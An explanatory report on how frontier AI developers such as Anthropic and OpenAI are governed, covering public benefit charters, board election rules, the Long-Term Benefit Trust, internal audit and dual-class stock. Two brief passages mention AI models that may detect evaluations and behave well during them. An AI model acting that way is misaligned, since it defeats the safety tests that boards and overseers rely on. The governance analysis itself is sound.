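# Corporate governance tools for AI developers: charters, boards, ethics boards and internal audit

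## What these tools are and which decisions they are meant to influence

Corporate governance is the set of rules and bodies that determine who in a company may make which decisions, and who checks the people making them. In most companies, it is mainly concerned with whether managers look after investors' capital. In a frontier developer, a company that trains AI models at or near the current limit of capability, a bad decision can also hurt people who have never invested in the company or used its products. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, told prospective investors in 2026 that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, 2026). In CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, David Hsu of the Wharton School called this "a governance issue with potentially societal consequences".

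An AI developer has four main governance tools. Its charter, the founding document, can name a purpose other than profit. Board rules can set who picks the directors and what a committee of directors may block. An AI ethics board, a standing group inside or outside the company, can review projects or policies and give advice or binding decisions. Internal audit, a team independent of management, can test whether the company's risk controls work and report its findings to the board. Each tool is meant to make cautious decisions easier to take and harder to reverse.

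### How a company is governed

Delaware law serves as the standard case because Anthropic is a Delaware corporation and the practice note *Fiduciary Duties of the Board of Directors* (2023) describes Delaware as a leading jurisdiction of incorporation.

A company's founding document is its charter (in Delaware, the certificate of incorporation), which sets its purpose, its classes of shares and the votes that go with each. The bylaws, which rank below the charter, are internal rules on matters such as meetings and officers. Under the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law*, the bylaws normally set the number of directors, but if the charter fixes the number, only a charter amendment can change it. Fixing the number in the charter therefore makes it harder for anyone to outvote a cautious majority by adding directors.

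Stockholders provide the capital and elect the directors, but the board alone has authority over daily operations, as the online law casebook Open Casebook explains. Holders of a majority of the voting shares can normally remove a director with or without cause. One exception applies when the charter lets one class of shares elect certain directors, because only the holders of that class can then remove those directors without cause. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company files before first selling stock to the public, describes such a class. It lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of financially disinterested trustees, elect and remove a majority of the directors.

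The directors decide by majority vote. The State of Delaware's *The Delaware Way* lists long-term strategy and the hiring and firing of executive officers among their decisions. The chief executive and the managers below run the work, which at an AI developer means allocating computing power, setting research priorities and preparing launches. The board, or a committee to which it has given the power, can order an engineer to halt a launch, but a single director cannot.

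Directors owe the corporation and its stockholders fiduciary duties of loyalty and care. The duty of loyalty requires them to act in good faith in the corporation's interest rather than their own, and to keep the corporation within its charter. The duty of care requires them to inform themselves about what is material to a decision and to read management's reports critically. Courts enforce the duty of care lightly. Under the business judgment rule, a court will not second-guess a decision that a majority with no conflicts of interest made with due care and in good faith, even if it later proves unwise.

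The rule strongly protects directors who delay or approve the launch of a dangerous model after informed discussion, even if the delay proves needless and expensive or the launch goes badly. The law therefore gives boards wide discretion over how cautious to be, and the charter can influence how they use it. Directors of a public benefit corporation (PBC) must balance the stockholders' financial interests against the interests of people the company affects and a public purpose named in the charter. Anthropic and OpenAI's commercial arm are both PBCs, as Stokel-Walker notes in *As Anthropic Goes Public* (2026).

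### The decisions at stake

Four kinds of decision recur:

- Starting, continuing or stopping a training run. New capabilities can emerge during training, and Anthropic's prospectus warns that some may stay undiscovered until a deployed model has caused a serious incident, according to Wang and Soni (2026), in *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing*.
- Using a model inside the company. Anthropic's models write a large and growing share of its code and do part of its research, including safety research. Nolan quotes the filing's warning that misbehaviour there could introduce vulnerabilities "into the training of future models". All of this can happen before any customer sees the model, so a check that applies only at public launch may come too late.
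- Releasing a model to customers. Anthropic says that it regularly makes judgement calls about whether a model is safe enough, as NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports. The term "release decision" covers both this and internal use: it means making a model available, inside or outside the company, with given safeguards.
- Selling to a risky customer, or for a risky use. Anthropic refused to let the US government use its models for any lawful purpose, a formula that took in mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 President Trump said he had directed all federal agencies to stop using its technology, and the Department of War designated the company a supply-chain risk. By Nolan's account, a district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, a divided appeals panel upheld the designation in September, and the company has asked the full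 court to rehear the case.

### Why the pull is towards speed

In its prospectus, Anthropic is unusually frank about the commercial pressure to keep releasing models. Wang and Soni report that the company ties customer usage, and therefore revenue, to new models and calls a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases inherent to staying at the frontier. TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions* reports that more than 80% of the company's revenue in the latest quarter came from models less than six months old. It also cites an estimate by the research institute Epoch AI that openly downloadable models trail closed ones by about four months on average. On those figures, if a developer held back its next model for half a year, open models would roughly catch up with the one it was selling. Anthropic concedes that its safety measures could slow its progress relative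 to competitors without similar constraints.

Existing spending commitments add to this. Since late 2025 Anthropic has committed to paying at least $417 billion for chips and servers, however its business performs. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives third-quarter revenue of $16.8 billion, and at that rate the commitments equal a little over six years of sales. TechCentral.ie's figure of nearly 13 years overstates the burden because it uses the pace of early 2026, and sales were growing fast. Even so, customers pay largely by use while many of the company's costs are fixed, so slow growth would quickly strain its finances. Safety work draws on the same limited funds, and it received about 6% of the computing power that Anthropic used for AI research in a sample week in July.

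Investors may push in the same direction. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that some would discount the stock of a company bound to a public purpose. Employees who hold stock gain when the valuation rises, and a successful launch can raise it, so those who test a model have a financial reason to hope it passes. How much this sways them is unknown, and they may also care a great deal about safety. Their financial interest matters more where staff have formal power, as at Anthropic, where, on Mowshowitz's reading, the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

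Anthropic could still delay a launch. Mowshowitz notes that it has $131 billion on hand and had positive cash flow in the first half of 2026, so one late launch would probably not ruin it, and the company says it believes the market will reward safe systems. But it also told investors that the returns on its safety spending are unclear, and it released a new version of its Opus model ten days after its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for the industry to pace itself. Mowshowitz takes the filing to mean that Anthropic will not slow down alone.

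### Who reports to whom

Companies in finance, aviation and many other industries divide the work of checking according to the three lines model, which the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA) publishes. Operating teams, the first line, build the product and are responsible for its risks. Risk and compliance staff, the second line, support and challenge those teams. Internal audit, the third line, checks the other two. *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2022) applies the model to AI companies. It puts the research lead in charge of a project in the first line, the chief risk officer and usually the legal team in the second, and the head of internal audit in the third. The model was formerly called "three lines of defence". According to the Chartered IIA's *Explained* (2020), the revised model drops "defence" because the word suggested controlling and avoiding risk.

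Authority in a company runs from the stockholders to the board, the chief executive and then the operating teams. Reports travel back up the same path, which is a weakness because each report passes through people whose own work it describes. Internal audit therefore has a separate line to the board.

| Tool | Where it stands | What it acts on | To whom it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charter | Above the board | The directors' powers and duties, and who elects them | Whoever has the power to amend it, normally board and stockholders together |
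| Board rules (bylaws, committee mandates) | At the level of the board | How directors decide, and what management must bring to them | The board and, for bylaws, the stockholders |
| AI ethics board | No fixed place: beside management, under the board or outside the company | Projects or policies | Whoever set it up |
| Internal audit | Inside the company but outside management's chain of command | Operating teams and risk staff | The board, usually through its audit committee |

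The Delaware Code provides for directors, committees of directors and officers, but not for ethics boards. A committee of directors can exercise most of the board's powers if the board grants them. A panel of outside academics has no such standing, although the statute allows a charter to give some of the board's powers to other people. Schuett suggests that an ethics board could do third-line work alongside internal audit, provided it is independent of management.

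### Four conditions for changing a decision

A body does not gain influence just by having a place on that map. To change a decision, it needs information about what is going to happen, authority over it, independence from the people it checks, and durability when those people resist. Information and independence address failures that critics have found in the three lines model elsewhere, which Schuett collects. The case for authority and durability comes more from the recent history of AI developers.

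Boards and risk staff have difficulty getting the information they need. Non-executive directors work part-time and depend heavily on what executives tell them, and risk staff may not realise that they see only what the operating teams choose to show. They also need the skill to judge the reports they receive. AI adds a technical difficulty, because a board could read every document in the company and still not know how dangerous a model is. Anthropic told investors that its models' possible awareness of being under evaluation significantly limits its ability to assess their safety, and CBS News reports Anthropic's warning that new models could develop too quickly for it to evaluate and safeguard them.

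A body that can only advise depends on the goodwill of whoever receives the advice, whereas one with authority can order a halt or block a decision by withholding its consent. According to Stokel-Walker, a memorandum with California's attorney general lets OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee halt a release even when the model meets the company's own safety thresholds. It is less clear whether Anthropic's board has similar authority. Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas told Stokel-Walker that he did not think he had seen any explicit mandate for deferring to the board on such questions.

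People who profit from a launch, or who owe their jobs to the person who wants it, tend to find reasons to approve it. Critics of the three lines model in banking complain that second-line staff are too close to the profit-seekers and adopt their appetite for risk. Ellen Aprill, a professor emerita at Loyola Law School, has a similar worry about OpenAI, where many directors of the controlling nonprofit also sit on the commercial board: "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits." But independent reviewers often have less information. Schuett points out that outside auditors may lack context and that companies may hesitate to show them sensitive research.

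The durability of a governance body's power matters only after the body has refused something. OpenAI's directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, but he was back four days later after a staff revolt and heavy pressure from investors. Resistance can also be slow and lawful. A critic quoted by Fortune (2026) said he would not be surprised if OpenAI asked the attorneys general to modify their 2025 agreement if its structure got in the way of a stock-market listing at a reasonable valuation. That is speculation about one company, but any protection that costs investors money creates a similar incentive to change it.

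### What would count as evidence

A body can satisfy all four conditions on paper and never change a decision. The best evidence that it has changed one is minutes, memos or consistent testimony showing that management meant to do one thing, the body objected, and the company did another. Such records seldom reach the public. Aprill says that it is "really hard to know how well a company is governed" because the law requires so little disclosure. Managers who expect a refusal may also never put the proposal forward, so even a body that works well could leave few reversals to document.

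The next best evidence that these tools influence decisions is a costly choice that the company would not otherwise have made. Anthropic's refusal of the government's terms was plainly costly, but the refusal alone does not show whether the trust, the charter or the board had any part in it. A chief executive with the same convictions might have refused at an ordinary company.

Statistical association, where companies or units that have a tool behave differently on average from those that lack it, is weaker evidence still. Schuett cites a survey of 37 heads of internal audit at multinational companies in Germany, in which managers of audited units perceived a greater decline in risk than managers of unaudited ones. The sample is small, and a perceived decline in risk may not be a real one. Schuett found no high-quality studies of whether the three lines model as a whole achieves its risk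 objectives. He offers some reasons that he admits are speculative: randomised trials of organisational structure are not feasible, companies implement the model in different ways, and scholars have an incentive to study financial performance instead. Frontier developers are also too few for much statistical work, so the data have to come from other industries, and Schuett doubts how well they apply to AI developers.

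The mere existence of a governance body is the weakest evidence that it works. In a 2015 survey of 14,518 internal audit professionals, 75% said that their organisation followed the three lines model. Schuett treats this popularity as only weak evidence for the model, since path dependence could also explain it. He also treats the scandals that the model failed to prevent as weak evidence against it, since the companies involved may have implemented it badly. A developer's announcement of a new safety committee is similarly weak evidence until someone can show what the committee stopped or changed.

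## Writing a public purpose into the company's charter

A company that delays a launch loses money, and its stockholders may ask what entitled the directors to impose that loss. The charter provides part of the answer. For example, testers who are uneasy about a finished model might want two more months to improve its safeguards, at a cost of $500 million in sales. *Public Good or Private Gain?* (Lévesque, 2026) gives Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of 2026 as $33.2 billion and its operating loss as $1.26 billion. At a company of that size, the delay would cost 1.5% of nine months' revenue, but it would increase the operating loss by about 40% if costs stayed the same.

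### What an ordinary corporation allows

Under the business judgment rule, directors of an ordinary Delaware corporation could almost certainly approve this delay. They need only a plausible link between waiting and the company's long-run value, which is easy to find because a model that helps someone attack a hospital's computers would bring lawsuits, regulatory action and lost customers. A court would not ask whether avoiding them was worth $500 million.

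Directors lose this freedom when they stop claiming that stockholders will benefit. In *eBay v. Newmark* (2010), the two men who controlled the classified-advertising site craigslist had adopted a plan that would heavily dilute eBay, a minority stockholder, if it bought more shares. They argued that the plan protected craigslist's culture of community service. The Delaware Court of Chancery struck it down, holding that directors of a for-profit corporation may not use such a defence to put that culture ahead of stockholder value. eBay had sued over the defensive measures, not over craigslist giving most listings away, so the ruling leaves directors a lot of room for generosity that might eventually be profitable. But the ruling is awkward for an AI developer, because its board is safe if it records that caution will be profitable in the long run, and less safe if it records that it is choosing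 caution even though this will probably never be profitable.

Directors have much less discretion when they sell the company. Under *Revlon v. MacAndrews & Forbes* (1986), once they have decided to sell control for cash, they must seek the best price reasonably available to stockholders. Stavros Gadinis of UC Berkeley said in an Associated Press story that Elon Musk's offer for Twitter was so far above the valuation by the directors' advisers that refusing it would have breached the directors' duties, even if they had thought Musk the wrong person to police public debate. The directors of an AI developer would face the same problem if the highest bidder planned to remove the safeguards.

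### What the public benefit statute changes

Delaware created the public benefit corporation in 2013. The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* requires such a company's charter to name at least one specific public benefit, which can be a positive effect on people other than stockholders or a "reduction of negative effects". The second option is useful for an AI developer because it lets the company count a prevented harm as a benefit.

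The directors must balance the public benefit named in the charter against the interests of stockholders and of the people affected by the company's conduct, but the statute sets no weights or order of priority. A director who gives safety nearly all the weight and one who gives it very little can both claim to have balanced these interests.

A court will find it hard to fault directors for how they balance stockholders' interests against the company's public purpose. A balancing decision satisfies a director's duties to the stockholders and the company if it is informed, disinterested and "not such that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Owning stock does not by itself make a director conflicted, so directors with large holdings can vote for a lucrative launch and still count as disinterested. A failure to balance does not count as bad faith or disloyalty, so the company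 can protect its directors from paying damages for it.

That last protection applies "unless the certificate of incorporation so provides". A company that wanted to bind its own directors could therefore write into its charter that failing to balance is a breach of loyalty. But stockholders who thought the board too cautious could invoke the clause as easily as those who thought it reckless, and directors facing personal liability might become reluctant to make any difficult decision.

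The public benefit corporation (PBC) form makes a clearer difference when a company is sold. A Delaware judge ruled in 2026 that a PBC need not get the highest reasonable price for its stock, according to CNA's *What is a public benefit corporation, the Anthropic legal structure?* (2026). Under that ruling, a board could reject a buyer for being careless. But this is a single ruling, and CNA notes that courts have decided very few cases in this field.

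#### The benefit report

At least once every two years, a PBC must send its stockholders a statement on how it has promoted the public benefit and the interests of those it affects. The statement must contain the board's objectives, the standards the board adopted to measure progress, factual information based on those standards, and an assessment of the company's success. The board therefore judges the company against standards it set itself, and the law does not require the company to publish the statement or have anyone outside check it.

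The statute lets a company's charter or bylaws require more frequent statements, publication of those statements, use of a third party's standard, or periodic outside certification. Some PBCs seek certification from B Lab, a nonprofit that assesses social and environmental practices, but that certification would be of little help in judging whether a language model is safe to release. A frontier developer would need standards of its own, and the people best placed to write them may be too close to the subject. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told the Associated Press that people inside the "Silicon Valley bubble" might not ask the right questions about how to measure public benefit.

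#### Who can sue

Only stockholders who own at least 2% of the outstanding shares, alone or as a group, can sue to enforce the balancing duty. At a company listed on a national exchange, shares worth $2 million are enough if that is less than 2%.

At the valuations of AI developers, the exception for listed companies greatly reduces the holding a shareholder needs to sue. Anthropic's shares closed at $97.17 on their first day of trading, as WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) reports, so 20,583 shares, worth about $2 million, would have been enough. The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026) puts the company's market value that day at about $1.3 trillion, so without the exception a shareholder would have needed 2% of that, or $26 billion. Listing therefore cut the required holding by a factor of about 13,000. OpenAI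 has not listed, so at the $1.25 trillion valuation it is reportedly seeking, a shareholder would need about $25 billion of its stock to sue.

A safety-minded group could pool $2 million in Anthropic stock to bring a derivative suit, in which a stockholder sues on the corporation's behalf. But Delaware generally requires the plaintiff to have owned stock when the company made the challenged decision. The group would also need to learn of an unsafe launch early enough to ask for an injunction, since damages are mostly unavailable. And most stockholders have little reason to sue over a release that raises the value of their shares.

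**The people whom the purpose is meant to protect cannot sue under the statute.** It states that the benefit provisions give directors no duty to anyone based on an interest in the public benefit or an interest affected by the company's conduct. If an Anthropic model helps criminals shut down a town's water supply, the residents may have a claim under ordinary liability law, but they cannot argue in court that Anthropic's directors gave their safety too little weight. OpenAI once declared that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity", but the directors of a Delaware corporation owe the public no such duty that it could enforce in court.

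#### Dropping the status

A PBC can also give up that status, which has been easier since 2020. Before then, a company needed the votes of two-thirds of its stock to delete or change its public benefit. Justia's *Public Benefit Corporations* (2017) reproduces the statute's old outline, in which section 363 covered the votes required for "certain amendments and mergers" and appraisal rights. Those rights let an objecting stockholder have a court value their shares and collect that amount in cash. Section 363 now deals only with mergers involving nonprofits.

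A PBC can now drop its purpose the same way it changes most other parts of its charter, with a board resolution and approval from a majority of the outstanding voting stock. The statute no longer sets a higher threshold, so a founder who wants the purpose to last has to write one into the charter. The amendments also made the status easier to adopt, and Veeva Systems, a software company listed since 2013, converted in 2021.

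### Choosing the words

Because the statute leaves so much to the directors, the wording of the purpose matters. Anthropic's purpose, to "responsibly develop and maintain advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity", is broad enough that it will not go out of date and covers harms that nobody foresaw when the founders wrote it. But the purpose includes developing AI, so a director who wants to launch can cite it as easily as one who wants to wait.

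Anthropic's founders think the company can lead on safety only if it also leads in technology and sales, according to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, which Morley, Berger and Simmerman wrote after serving as the company's outside counsel. If the founders are right, delaying a launch might harm humanity as well as the stockholders by letting a less careful rival get ahead. The argument may be correct, but it could be used to justify almost any launch, and the charter's wording doesn't specify when a board should stop accepting it.

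OpenAI's commercial company also has a broad mission, to "ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity", including by conducting or funding research. CNA reports that on safety and security issues, the company's 2025 certificate of incorporation requires the board to consider only the mission, rather than balance it against stockholders' interests.

Someone has to decide when the rule applies, for example whether a troubling test result is a safety issue or a matter of product quality or timing. Directors who want to launch can still conclude that the mission favours launching. A stockholder might also argue that a charter cannot tell directors to ignore an interest that the statute requires them to balance. It is unclear whether that argument would succeed, because there are few rulings.

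A more demanding option is a trigger, which obliges the company to take a specified action if a specified event occurs. The best-known example is in the OpenAI Charter of 2018, which is a published statement of principles, not a certificate of incorporation. Dario Amodei wrote most of it while he was OpenAI's vice president for research, according to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes*. Under the Charter's "assist clause", as the Future of Life Institute (2025) summarises it, OpenAI would stop competing with a value-aligned, safety-conscious project and start assisting it, to avoid a race in the late stages of developing artificial general intelligence. The clause applies if such a project comes close to succeeding before OpenAI does. The Charter gives "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical condition.

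The wording is unusually concrete for a promise of this kind, but OpenAI would judge every uncertain term itself: whether a rival shared its values, whether the rival was careful enough, and what its chances of success were. The Charter leaves the details to case-by-case agreements. A company could also decline to conclude that a competitor was both ahead and trustworthy, since competitors don't easily reach that conclusion about each other.

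A firmer version would go into the certificate of incorporation. It might bar the company from releasing a model that an outside evaluator finds can carry out a specified type of cyberattack, until the evaluator is satisfied with the safeguards. Delaware law lets a charter provision depend on outside facts, such as the evaluator's finding, if the charter makes clear how they affect the provision. But a precise trigger soon becomes outdated and doesn't cover dangers just outside its terms. It also depends on the test, so a model that detects the evaluation and behaves well during it would not trigger the ban.

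### What each charter does with the $500 million delay

The table shows how these wordings would apply to the board with the uneasy testers if the directors are informed and have no conflict of interest, and nobody is trying to buy the company.

| Wording | May the board delay? | Must it delay? | What remains unenforced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary charter | Yes, if it ties the delay to the company's long-run value | No | The public's safety, except where it affects that value |
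| PBC with a broad purpose, as at Anthropic | Yes, and it may give public safety as the reason | No, it must only balance | How much weight safety receives |
| PBC that puts the mission first on safety, as at OpenAI | Yes, and it may not count the lost sales | Only if it concludes that the mission requires a delay | How the directors classify the issue and read the mission |
| Certificate with a specific trigger (hypothetical) | Yes | Yes, once the event has occurred | Dangers outside the trigger, and breaches that no stockholder challenges |
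| Trigger in a published statement, as in OpenAI's 2018 Charter | Yes | No, though ignoring it breaks a public promise | The whole promise |

Every charter in the table allows the board to delay releasing the model. The charters differ in whether they stop directors who would rather release it, and only the hypothetical trigger in the certificate clearly does.

A flat ban in the charter on releasing a certain type of model may also widen the group of people able to stop such a release. The statute's ownership threshold applies to suits that enforce the balancing requirement. The ban is a separate rule, so a stockholder with far less than $2 million in shares could arguably ask a court to enforce it. The same reasoning might apply to OpenAI's rule on safety and security, which a stockholder could then enforce with a handful of shares rather than $25 billion of stock. No ruling settles either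 point, but drafters have reason to keep a safety rule separate from the balancing clause.

The broad purpose does improve the record of why directors acted. Directors of an ordinary corporation who delay out of concern for the public have an incentive to write down a commercial reason instead. Because directors of a public benefit corporation can write down their real reason, a later board, auditor or regulator can see what they thought the danger was and how much they were willing to give up to avoid it.

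### How companies with the status have behaved

There is little evidence on whether PBCs behave differently from other companies, and the best-documented question is whether they produce their reports. J. Haskell Murray's *An Early Report on Benefit Reports* (2015) found that fewer than one in ten of the benefit corporations it examined had complied with their states' reporting rules. Those were mostly very small companies soon after the form was created, and a frontier developer with a large legal department would be unlikely to miss a filing. Still, the finding shows that companies can ignore a reporting duty that has no real enforcement. Failures are even harder to count in Delaware, because the statement goes to stockholders and not to the public.

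Investors have been willing to back PBCs. Michael Dorff, James Hicks and Steven Davidoff Solomon, in *The Future or Fancy?* (2021), studied early-stage investment in PBCs and found conventional venture capital funds among the backers. Anthropic's flotation suggests the same willingness on a far larger scale. Axios had thought that some investors might discount the stock, but the shares sold at $83, above the target range of $70 to $78, and rose 17% on the first day. The price may still have included a discount, since there is no equivalent company without a public purpose to compare it with. A less comfortable explanation for the demand is that investors do not expect the purpose to cost them much.

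xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, shows how quietly the status can disappear. It began in 2023 as a benefit corporation in Nevada. CNBC reported in August 2025, from state records, that xAI had ended that status by May 2024, when Musk was suing OpenAI for abandoning its own public mission. The public thus learned of the change more than a year late. Nevada's law is not Delaware's, and the records do not reveal why xAI made the change. In 2026 Musk announced that he would dissolve xAI as a separate company and fold it into SpaceX, according to Mint's *Elon Musk is dissolving his AI company. What that means*.

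Lévesque compares Google, an ordinary corporation, with OpenAI and Anthropic, and concludes that all three "ultimately move to the beat of the market", whatever their structure. If so, the PBC form has made little difference. But the comparison covers only three companies, which differ in much besides their charters. The conclusion also seems too sweeping, since Anthropic refused the US government's terms against its own immediate financial interest. OpenAI scrapped the release of its latest model in September 2026 because of security concerns, as its mission-first rule would call for, though a company with any charter might have held back a model that failed its tests.

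### A permission without a duty

Tallarita (2024), in *Who Will Enforce AI's Social Purpose?*, draws on Musk's lawsuit to argue that even well-intentioned planners find it hard to commit a company to an enforceable social purpose, and that relying on AI companies to regulate themselves could be a fatal mistake. On this view, directors of a PBC can no longer claim that the law makes them put profit first, but nobody can make them put anything else first. That claim was already a poor excuse, since an ordinary board could approve the $500 million delay too.

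Legal permission to weigh the public interest matters to directors who already want to be cautious. Few boards go to the limit of what a court would tolerate, since their lawyers tend to advise a margin of safety. A statute that lets directors weigh the public interest openly makes it much easier for those lawyers to advise that a cautious decision is safely within the law. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* cites the decision whether to deploy an AI system as an example of where the company's board has this "legal latitude". The permission also survives some changes in control. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that the directors would still have to follow the public benefit provisions even if someone not bound by the mission acquired the trust's special stock.

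This reply seems right but incomplete, because much depends on who the directors are and who is pressing them. *Artificial Intelligence Developments in the Law*, in the Harvard Law Review, argues that duties to consider the wider public mainly protect a board against its shareholders, whose lawsuits, campaigns and votes are the usual source of pressure on a company. For a private AI company, the larger threat may come from the people and firms around it, as it did for OpenAI in November 2023. OpenAI's directors had no fiduciary duty to increase profits for shareholders, which gave them more freedom than any PBC statute does, but they still lost to the staff, Microsoft and other investors within days. The legal protection matters more to Anthropic now that it has public stockholders. But Anthropic had already decided that giving directors this latitude was not enough, and had added a trust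 with the power to choose most of them.

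## Choosing who elects and removes the directors

Directors can cite a broad purpose clause to support or oppose the $500 million delay, so the board's decision depends on who chose them and who can remove them. Anthropic gave this as its reason for going beyond the public benefit form. In an ordinary company, stockholders control all the main ways of holding directors to account, which pushes directors to favour stockholders' financial interests. The general public may suffer much of the harm from a dangerous release, but it has no vote and, unlike customers, workers and suppliers, no contract through which to bargain with the company.

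Control of board seats gives only imprecise influence over the board's decisions, because directors' fiduciary duties do not require them to obey whoever elected them. The elector's influence comes from picking people whose judgement it trusts, and from those people knowing they can lose their seats.

### Who could hold the votes

By default, ordinary stockholders elect and remove the directors, with one vote per share. Stockholders are sometimes more cautious than management. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* reports that Meta agreed in August 2026 to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns over children's safety, after years of resisting shareholder activists who had raised the subject at annual meetings. But most people buy stock for the return, and a launch that puts other people at risk can still raise the share price.

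Founders can keep control by holding stock with extra votes, as Mark Zuckerberg does at Meta, which is why those activists could not win. Investors then can't overrule the founder, whether the founder is careful or reckless. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) cites figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter showing that 15 of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock. Since 1980, technology companies that listed with more than one class have beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while those with a single class trailed by 2.4 points. That doesn't show that founder control improves performance, because the founders of the most sought-after companies are in the best position to demand extra votes.

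A company can also let a body that nobody owns elect and remove its directors. This body can be a nonprofit parent, such as the OpenAI Foundation, which appoints and removes the directors of OpenAI's commercial company. A nonprofit parent usually also owns a large stake in the company, so it has a financial interest in the same launches it may need to stop. A trust that holds only votes avoids this conflict, but its trustees lose no money if they neglect the job.

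When a company owns an AI developer, control of the developer depends on who elects the parent company's directors. Google bought the AI laboratory DeepMind in 2014. DeepMind's leaders spent years seeking a legal structure that would give it more independence, but The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that Google had ended the talks. Google DeepMind's managers therefore answer to Google's managers, and ultimately to the board of Google's parent, Alphabet. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold a majority of Alphabet's shareholder votes. A parent can fund a long delay from its other businesses, but it can also overrule a cautious laboratory without any outsider hearing of it.

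Anthropic combines a trust with founder control and a stock-market listing.

### How the trust came to choose most of the board

Anthropic wrote an early version of the trust, the Long-Term Benefit Committee, into its first-round investment documents in 2021. The committee was not due to elect a director until 2023, and in the meantime the company had lawyers look for weaknesses in the design. The trust itself began in 2023, when Anthropic closed its third funding round and created a class of stock, Class T, solely for the trust.

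The trust's powers grew in steps. Morley and colleagues describe a five-member board on which the trust would elect one director, then two, then three, as time passed or Anthropic reached fundraising milestones. Anthropic promised that the trust would elect a majority within four years, whether or not it reached those milestones. Anthropic chose this gradual approach because it thought young firms often work best when they have few people to consult, and because it wanted time to correct an experimental design before the stakes rose.

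The trust was slow to use these powers. Longterm Wiki's *Source Check*, an automated check of a claim about Anthropic's charter, dates the last step to November 2024. By then the trust had appointed one director, Jay Kreps, the chief executive of the software company Confluent. It added Reed Hastings, the co-founder of Netflix, in May 2025. The business ethics professor Ewan Kingston notes that trust-appointed directors became a majority only on 14 April 2026, when Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of Novartis, joined the board. Anthropic kept its four-year promise with more than a year to spare, but if the wiki's date is right, the trust took about 17 months to use its strongest power, electing a majority of the board. The delay is as consistent with a careful search as with a passive trust.

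#### The trustees

The trust has five seats. Anthropic's board chose the first trustees after a year-long search, and since then the trustees have elected their own successors to one-year terms. The trustees must consult the company's directors and chief executive about appointments but don't need their consent. The trustees can request any information from the company that is reasonably appropriate to the trust's purpose. The company may refuse in some cases, for example to protect customers' confidential information.

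Lichtenberg lists four trustees as of October 2026, with one seat vacant:

- Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative.
- Richard Fontaine, who runs the Center for a New American Security, a national security think tank.
- Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve, who joined in June 2026.
- Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who advises the US government on national security and joined in October 2026.

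Shah is the only one of the original five trustees still serving. Another was Paul Christiano, the founder of the Alignment Research Center, which works on making AI systems reliably do what people intend. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body", and the current trustees' careers fit that description. In Anthropic's announcement of Bernanke's appointment, its president, Daniela Amodei, spoke of the company's responsibility to understand AI's economic effects. Trustees whose main task is to pick directors may need good judgement of people more than technical knowledge. But they also have to notice when a director they appointed has accepted a weak argument that a model is safe, which is hard if none of them has worked on AI safety.

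The trust has the same purpose as the company, and it has no beneficiaries who could sue it. The trust agreement allows the company, and groups of stockholders who have held enough stock for long enough, to enforce its terms. It does not give the public that right, and neither does the public benefit statute.

### What each class of stock votes on

The October 2026 prospectus set out five classes of common stock. The trust elects four of the seven directors, and the other classes divide the rest of the votes.

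| Class | Who holds it | What it votes on | Economic rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and other investors | General matters, with one vote per share and 49.9% of the votes in total | Yes |
| N | Mainly strategic business partners, including Amazon and Google | Nothing, unless the law requires it | Yes |
| T | The trust (one share) | The election and removal of four directors | No |
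| F | Founder LLC, a company that belongs to the seven co-founders (one share) | General matters, with 50.1% of the votes, including the election of the other three directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |

The Class A shares began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. By the next day, the company and its founders had sold 1.127 billion of them at $83 each, according to Anthropic (2026).

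The Class F share has no fixed number of votes. Its votes always equal 50.1% of the total on general matters, however many Class A shares exist. Suppose, for round numbers, that there are 1,000 million Class A votes. These make up 49.9% of the total, so the Class F share casts

$$1{,}000 \times \frac{50.1}{49.9} \approx 1{,}004 \text{ million votes.}$$

If every Class A holder votes against the founders, the founders still win by about 4 million votes. If Anthropic issues another 500 million Class A shares, the founders' single Class F share will carry about 1,506 million votes, so the company can raise money indefinitely without weakening the founders' voting control. In practice their margin would be wider, because many small investors never vote. If holders cast 70% of the Class A votes, the founders would have about 59% of the total.

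The seven founders also hold a total of about 1.7 billion Class A shares, including certain stock options, based on the holdings that Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reproduces from the amended prospectus. Mascarenhas and Lipschultz's *Anthropic IPO raises $107.3 billion, surpassing SpaceX's record debut* reports that the founders sold only 23.6 million shares in the offering. So even without the Class F share, they could probably outvote everyone who bought in the offering, but not necessarily those buyers and all the earlier investors combined.

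Each of the seven founders, including the chief executive, Dario Amodei, has one vote on how to use the Class F share, and a majority normally decides. Any four founders can therefore determine the outcome of an ordinary stockholder vote. Libnanews reports that some decisions need more than a majority of the founders, and that if no majority forms, the share generally follows the split among Class A votes. If one founder abstains or leaves, the other six could split three against three on a yes-or-no question, and ordinary investors would in effect decide.

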